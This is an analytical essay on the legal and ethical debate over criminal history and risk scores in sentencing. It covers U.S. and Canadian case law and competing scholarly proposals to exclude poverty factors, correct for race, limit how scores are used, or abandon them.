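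Prior record can also become part of the offence itself. In Texas, a person with an earlier felony conviction who commits a third-degree felony faces the punishment for a second-degree felony. Maryland makes it a separate crime to possess a gun after certain convictions, and Minnesota turns repeated misdemeanours into felonies. A commission that reduced every criminal history score to zero would leave these laws in place, because only the legislature can repeal them.

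Minnesota's reformed sentencing grid was designed to rely less on prior record, but it counts one type of prior conviction as part of the severity of the new crime. The recommended sentence for a drunk driver who killed someone used to be 50% longer if the driver had a serious driving conviction from the previous ten years. The commission replaced that increase with a higher severity ranking for these cases.

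## Legal and ethical arguments: exclude factors, correct for race, change the use, or abandon scores

A sentencing commission can reduce the weight of prior record without a court's approval. It is much harder for a defendant to persuade a court to strike down a risk score on the ground that Black people tend to score higher, and that difficulty has shaped what American scholars propose.

### Why racial impact rarely wins in court

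Under the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that classify people by race. The state must have a compelling reason for such a law and must tailor it narrowly to that reason. Laws that classify by sex face a somewhat milder test. Slobogin (2021) explains in *Preventive Justice* that most other laws need only a rational basis, which can rest on common sense instead of data.

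A race-blind score classifies nobody by race, so courts normally apply their most lenient equal protection test to it, however large its racial impact. Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), they apply a stricter test if officials adopted the score for a discriminatory purpose. The Supreme Court added in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) that knowing about a harmful effect is not enough, because lawmakers must have acted at least partly to bring it about.

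The Court applied the same rule to sentencing in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). Georgia had sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a White police officer. His lawyers relied on a study of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases. After adjustment for 39 other factors, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was White as when the victim was Black. The Court assumed that the study was valid but ruled against McCleskey, five votes to four. It held that he had to prove that the decision-makers in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose, or that the legislature had kept the death penalty because of its racial effect.

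Harcourt's argument about prior record would fail this test because he describes how records came to track race over several decades and doesn't accuse anyone of choosing them to hide the use of race. Slobogin thinks the developers of risk instruments probably want to avoid racial disparity. Even Black defendants who challenged the heavy federal penalties for crack cocaine with strong statistics never proved a discriminatory purpose.

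The best-known American ruling on risk scores in sentencing, *State v. Loomis* (2016), didn't test the racial argument. Eric Loomis argued that a Wisconsin judge had violated his right to due process by considering his COMPAS score, because he couldn't check the secret formula, the score described groups rather than him, and it took account of his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It allowed judges to consider the score, but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required a written warning to judges that some studies had raised questions about whether such tools rate minority defendants too high.

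*Loomis* left the equal protection question open for both race and sex. As Slobogin notes, the court did say that a tool that ignores sex will misclassify both men and women, which suggests how it might have ruled on the use of sex. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

Federal civil rights law once offered another route. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars race discrimination by bodies that receive federal money, and Justice Department regulations extended the ban to neutral practices with an unjustified racial effect, known as disparate impact. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private citizens have been unable to sue under those regulations, so enforcement depended on the government. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as the law allows, and that December the Justice Department repealed its Title VI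 disparate-impact rules.

States can go further than federal law. California's Racial Justice Act, in force since 2021, rejects *McCleskey* in the state's courts. A defendant can use statistics to show that people of his race more often get longer sentences for the same offence in the same county, and that he got a longer sentence than others in a similar position. He doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate.

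The Act also deals with the problem that adjusting for prior record can hide unequal policing. It treats conviction history as a possible reason for a difference in sentences, but if the defence offers evidence that racially biased policing may have affected that history, the court has to consider that evidence. This comes close to writing Harcourt's second premise into law. The defendant still has to find the evidence, and the crime surveys suggest this will be easier for drug convictions than for robbery.

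Canada's Supreme Court reached a different result in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), but on statutory grounds. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and risk. A Canadian statute requires the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners is as accurate as possible. The Court held that the service had breached this duty because it had known for years of doubts about whether the tools worked for Indigenous people and had not resolved them, although nobody had proved that the tools were biased. The Court rejected Ewert's constitutional claims, including the one about equality.

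*Ewert* therefore concerns predictive bias. A tool that predicted equally well for Indigenous and other prisoners would satisfy the duty even if it gave Indigenous prisoners much higher scores. For American defendants, the useful part of the ruling is the burden of proof, since Canada's Supreme Court made officials responsible for checking a tool they had reason to doubt.

### Excluding poverty and keeping prior record

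Starr (2013), in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, challenges the factors that scoresheets openly count, which avoids the problem of proving discriminatory purpose. Of the LSI-R's 54 questions, the first ten cover criminal history, the next ten cover work and schooling, and others cover trouble paying bills and reliance on social assistance. The form adds points for unemployment, so the classification is explicit.

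Starr's main precedent is *Bearden v. Georgia* (1983). Bearden lost his job while on probation and couldn't pay his fine and restitution. One of Georgia's arguments for imprisoning him was that poverty made him more likely to commit crimes. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument, saying that imprisoning him on that ground would be "little more than punishing a person for his poverty". In *Statistical Discrimination* (2023), Starr argues that a score that adds points for unemployment also punishes people for poverty, though with better statistics. She accepts that poorer people are rearrested more often, but says that the Court has forbidden the state to use that generalisation against an individual.

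Under *Bearden*, courts should also consider whether the state has alternatives. Starr's alternative is to drop the poverty items. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, uses only age and criminal history and has done well in validation studies. The poverty items also add little certainty about any one person. If a tool correctly gives a group of defendants a 45% chance of committing a new crime, 55% of them still won't commit one.

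Slobogin answers that no court has read *Bearden* so broadly. The opinion allows a judge to consider employment history and financial resources when choosing the original sentence, and it rejects poverty as the sole reason for imprisonment. No instrument relies on poverty alone. Starr replies that the passage on finances was about ensuring that people who can't pay a fine are still punished, and doesn't support treating the poor as dangerous. Her reading fits the context better, but it remains untested. She found no published decision in which a defence lawyer had used *Bearden* against a risk score. Indiana's supreme court, the only state supreme court to endorse the LSI-R at sentencing, did so in 2010 in a challenge under state law.

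Starr objects to the use of demographic, economic and family factors, and notes that criminal history is already central to sentencing. Her concern is what a state may hold against a person, and a conviction is at least a finding about something that person did. Harcourt is more concerned about criminal history because he focuses on the racial make-up of prisons, where a point for an old conviction worsens racial disparity as much as a point for unemployment does, or more.

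Starr's proposal could therefore achieve its aim without addressing Harcourt's concern that risk has collapsed into prior record. A tool that uses only age and criminal history takes that collapse about as far as it can go. In the federal PCRA, for example, scoring only the criminal history domain would have removed the points for unemployment but left the racial gap unchanged in standard deviations.

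Starr calls it indefensible to punish people for living in high-crime neighbourhoods, but acknowledges that these residents have no special legal protection, so the precedents on poverty are harder to apply. Slobogin would require any such factor to improve prediction by more than a trivial amount. Neighbourhood would probably fail that test, since it barely improved Jabri's predictions of rearrest in Broward County. A commission could therefore leave neighbourhood out without deciding whether Starr is right about the Constitution.

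The law professor Sandra Mayson raises a more basic objection to exclusion. In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), she recalls that when she was a public defender in New Orleans, police constantly arrested Black men for trivial things, so three past arrests revealed little about a Black man. White men were seldom arrested, so three arrests were a sign of real trouble. A race-blind score treats a Black man and a White man with three arrests each alike, which overstates the Black man's risk relative to the White man's.

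According to Mayson, the developers Richard Berk and Marie VanNostrand each found in their data that past misdemeanour convictions were less predictive for people of colour. Pennsylvania's commission replaced past arrests with convictions in its proposed instrument because the meaning of arrests differed so much by race, which made the instrument somewhat less accurate. But in the PCRA study, criminal history predicted new arrests about equally well for Black and White people, so a designer has to check each type of record in each place.

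### Correcting for race under a colour-blind Constitution

If leaving race out can make a score less fair, designers might do better to use it. Yang and Dobbie would use race to estimate how much weight to give each factor, then ignore race when scoring individuals. They acknowledge that many lawyers will assume this is illegal.

Yang and Dobbie defend their correction under two accounts of the purpose of equal protection. Under the anticlassification principle, the state must treat people as individuals and not sort them by race. Yang and Dobbie say their method complies because two defendants who differ only in race always get the same score. Under the antisubordination principle, the state must not add to the disadvantage of groups that have long suffered it. They say their method complies with this too, because it is meant to stop race from raising Black defendants' scores indirectly.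 If a court applied strict scrutiny anyway, they would argue that correcting historical bias is a compelling interest and that their method is narrowly tailored to it.

That last argument became much weaker in June 2023, when the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Court said that, outside higher education, it had recognised only two compelling interests that justified using race: remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, and preventing imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot. A general history of unequal policing probably doesn't count as specific, identified discrimination. A city where a court had already found illegal stops or arrests might have a better case.

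The claim that the correction isn't a racial classification has held up better. The corrected score never treats two defendants differently when they differ only in race, whereas an admissions officer who considers race may treat two such applicants differently. Starr, who wrote before the ruling, points out that the Court had never applied strict scrutiny to a race-neutral policy merely because its designers wanted to reduce disparity. Texas, for example, openly adopted a plan to keep its universities diverse by admitting students from the top of every high school class, and no justice questioned that plan in two rounds of litigation over the state's other admissions rules. In 2024 the Court also declined to hear a challenge to a race-neutral admissions policy at a Virginia magnet school, though such a refusal sets no precedent.

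A White defendant could still bring a serious challenge. In Yang and Dobbie's invented example, the correction raises the predicted risk of everyone without a record, and most of those people are White. A White defendant in that group could argue that his score went up because officials had put race into the calculation. The officials could answer that the old score was too low because his clean record had served as a proxy for being White. That is a good statistical answer, but it is uncertain whether it would persuade a court that distrusts any official use of race.

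Slobogin defends a bolder correction, which would let the same record count differently for people of different races. In New Orleans, for example, a Black man with three arrests would get a lower score than a White man with the same number. Slobogin argues that this corrects an error the government created through biased policing, so the state has no legitimate interest in keeping that error. On the facts of the example, the corrected scores would be more accurate.

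They would also rate the White man as more dangerous because he is White. In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), a death penalty case in which a psychologist had linked being Black to future violence, the Supreme Court called it "patently unconstitutional" for a state to argue that a defendant's race makes him dangerous. Slobogin replies that the score reflects what an arrest means, not what a race means, but that is a subtle distinction for a judge to draw. A designer would also have to know how biased the local police were, and Mayson observes that hardly anyone knows this.

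Mayson mainly objects to a different correction, which adjusts the results until Black and White defendants have the same error rates or the same share of high scores. Suppose equal false positive rates require a cut-off of 15% for White defendants and 25% for Black defendants. A man with a 20% chance of rearrest is then high risk if he is White and low risk if he is Black. Mayson thinks this is no longer risk assessment, because people with the same risk should get the same rating. People who demand equal error rates want equal treatment for defendants who will turn out to be law-abiding, but the judge cannot know at sentencing who they are.

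She also worries that equalising false positive rates could leave Black residents worse off, though the change is meant to help them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated from the Broward County data that equalising the rates without detaining more people would increase violent crime by 7%, and much of that crime could happen in Black neighbourhoods.

Mayson accepts that arrests can be a poor measure of offending, but she draws a stricter conclusion than her critics do. She argues that courts should stop predicting arrests for minor offences if those arrests give a racially distorted picture of crime. If the data on serious crime are also too poor, she argues, the state has no basis for locking anyone up on a prediction.

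None of this is an objection to Yang and Dobbie's method, because it leaves in place any disparity that comes from longer criminal records. For the same reason, their method would not satisfy Harcourt.

### Changing what a score can do

Slobogin, like Skeem and Lowenkamp, accepts that scores will differ by race and tries to limit the harm. All three rely on desert, the punishment a person deserves for the crime, to set the outer limits of a sentence. Slobogin would have parole boards release people once they have served the minimum deserved sentence, unless a risk instrument shows a high risk of violent crime. He cites an estimate from an audit of prisoners in three states that about half could be released if danger to the public were the only reason to hold them.

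Slobogin would also make the score hard to override. Virginia's judges sometimes reject a low-risk rating because the defendant has prior convictions, although the score already counts them. Officials adjust scores upwards more often than downwards, and these adjustments tend to make the predictions less accurate.

An invented example shows how much the limits matter for Harcourt's forecast. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people enter prison every year and each serves seven years, so the prison holds 1,400 people, half of them Black. The state then adopts a deserved range of five to nine years. Prisoners with a high risk of violence, who make up 15% of the Black prisoners and 10% of the White prisoners, serve nine years. Everyone else serves five.

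| Rule | Black prisoners | White prisoners | Black share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone serves 7 years | 700 | 700 | 50.0% |
| 5 years, or 9 if high risk | 560 | 540 | 50.9% |
| 5 years, or 20 if high risk | 725 | 650 | 52.7% |

With the nine-year limit, the prison population shrinks by about a fifth and its Black share rises by less than one percentage point. Without the limit, the high-risk group could serve 20 years, and the prison would hold more Black people than before the reform. Most of the protection for Black prisoners comes from the limit, and the score only determines who benefits within it.

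The protection depends on how the state sets the range. In the Maryland example, a robber's record more than doubled the midpoint of his recommended range. If that higher range counts as what he deserves, his record has already harmed him before anyone calculates his risk, and a risk score will then count it again. To avoid this, the state would need to base the range almost entirely on the current crime.

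It would also need a definition of high risk. Even in the PCRA's top category, only about a fifth of people were arrested for a new violent offense during the follow-up. If a 20% chance justifies four more years in prison, most of the people who serve them would not have been arrested for violence in that time. If it doesn't, almost everyone would be released early, which is what Slobogin wants but may be more than legislators will accept.

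Mayson questions why a high score should lead to more prison. Blame is a moral judgement about what someone chose to do, while risk is an estimate of what might happen, so a victim of bad circumstances can be as risky as a ruthless manipulator. Mayson therefore argues that risk alone never justifies punishment, and that the right response is whatever would reduce the danger with the least burden. For most people, that could mean help with housing, work, treatment or a suspended driving licence.

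Using risk scores to assign help instead of prison time would change the consequences of a racial gap in scores. A Black defendant with a mistakenly high score would receive help he didn't need instead of extra months in prison. This use would also respond to a limitation of the scores that Starr points out. A judge choosing between one and two years in prison needs to know how the second year would affect the chance of reoffending, but a risk score estimates only how likely the person is to reoffend. A high-risk person might be just as likely to reoffend after two years as after one.

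Mayson's example is a federal court programme in Philadelphia called Supervision to Aid Reentry, where she once volunteered. It accepts people leaving prison whom the PCRA rates at medium to high risk of violence. Judges ask them what they need, and a team helps with jobs, housing, therapy and old traffic fines. Over eleven years, 15% of participants were rearrested or had their release revoked, compared with 35.8% of similar people outside the programme. People who join may be more determined to change than those who don't, which could account for some of the difference.

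Programmes meant to help people can also revert to controlling them. Mayson warns that focused deterrence, a policing strategy, was supposed to offer likely offenders both social support and a threat of tougher punishment, but that in practice the support tends to disappear. The Philadelphia programme also has sanctions, and closer contact with probation officers could contribute to the ratchet effect that Harcourt fears.

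Her proposal rests on the moral claim that locking up high-risk people compounds injustice. Crime and arrest are concentrated among disadvantaged people, and prison adds to the disadvantage that made them high-risk. In *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, the legal philosopher Hellman (2020) similarly argues that courts should ask why sex predicts a trait, and presumptively forbid its use if past injustice is the likely reason. A court that asked the same question about prior record would have to look beyond biased policing, because poor schools and segregated neighbourhoods may help explain even an accurate record of robberies.

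Slobogin objects that, by this reasoning, if unjust conditions make it wrong to act on risk, they should also make it wrong to punish the crimes those conditions produce. Mayson answers that punishment has another purpose, to condemn a wrong that someone has done, while managing risk is justified only by its results. That answer works as an argument against adding time for dangerousness, but it doesn't settle whether a long record makes someone more blameworthy. A judge could accept everything Mayson says about risk and still add years for prior record.

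### Abandoning scores

Harcourt would give up on prediction and shrink prisons by sending fewer people to them, which avoids the question of whom to release early. A legislature can do this without ranking anyone by risk, for instance by ending prison terms for a whole class of offences. The Vera Institute (2023), which campaigns against mass imprisonment, has proposed measures that need no risk score, including abolishing mandatory minimums, letting judges consider a community sentence for any conviction, and ending sentence increases for prior convictions. The Sentencing Project's *One in Five* also names reliance on criminal history as a cause of racial disparity in imprisonment.

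Slobogin objects on political grounds, arguing that officials and voters won't accept large cuts in imprisonment without some assurance that the people who stay out won't commit serious crimes. Harcourt grants that scores can give officials this political protection but thinks the racial harm is too great. The recent reforms partly support Harcourt, since Minnesota reduced the weight of prior record without adopting a new risk score. But its commission still used prediction to argue for the change, citing research on reoffending.

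Abandoning scores would help only if judges without them relied less on prior record, and there is little reason to expect that. Mayson points out that judges who predict for themselves consider mostly the same facts as an algorithm, above all criminal history, and may add biases of their own. Their reasoning is also harder to examine than a scoresheet.

Mayson concedes that the evidence that scores are more accurate than human judgement "is not watertight". Starr is more sceptical. In studies across many fields, statistical prediction is on average more accurate than expert judgement, but the advantage is neither large nor consistent, and the few studies of reoffending have mixed results. The case for keeping scores therefore can't rest on accuracy alone.

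Starr also offers some evidence that judges would sentence differently without risk scores. She gave participants two versions of the same crime and asked them to recommend sentences for both defendants. Participants who saw no risk scores tended to punish the lower-risk defendant more, apparently because small details made him seem more to blame, while those who saw the scores tended to punish the higher-risk defendant more. The experiment was small and used fictional cases, and real judges might react differently, but the result is consistent with the later study in which risk information made judges harsher towards a poor defendant. A score may make judges care more about future crime, as well as helping them predict who is likely to commit it.

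Removing the score might then shift judges' attention back to blame, which could shorten the sentence of a young, unemployed defendant with no record. It would do less for someone with a long record, because many judges treat prior convictions as a sign of greater blame as well as greater risk. The sentencing data are consistent with this. In Minnesota and Washington, prior record lengthened sentences through a guideline grid that wasn't designed as a risk score, and Virginia's racial disparities didn't clearly change when its judges began receiving scores.

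Pennsylvania has come close to following Harcourt's advice. Campaigners called the proposed instrument racist and urged the state to reject it. The commission eventually adopted a version with a narrower role, which judges overwhelmingly ignore. But they still start from a guideline grid that counts every defendant's prior record.
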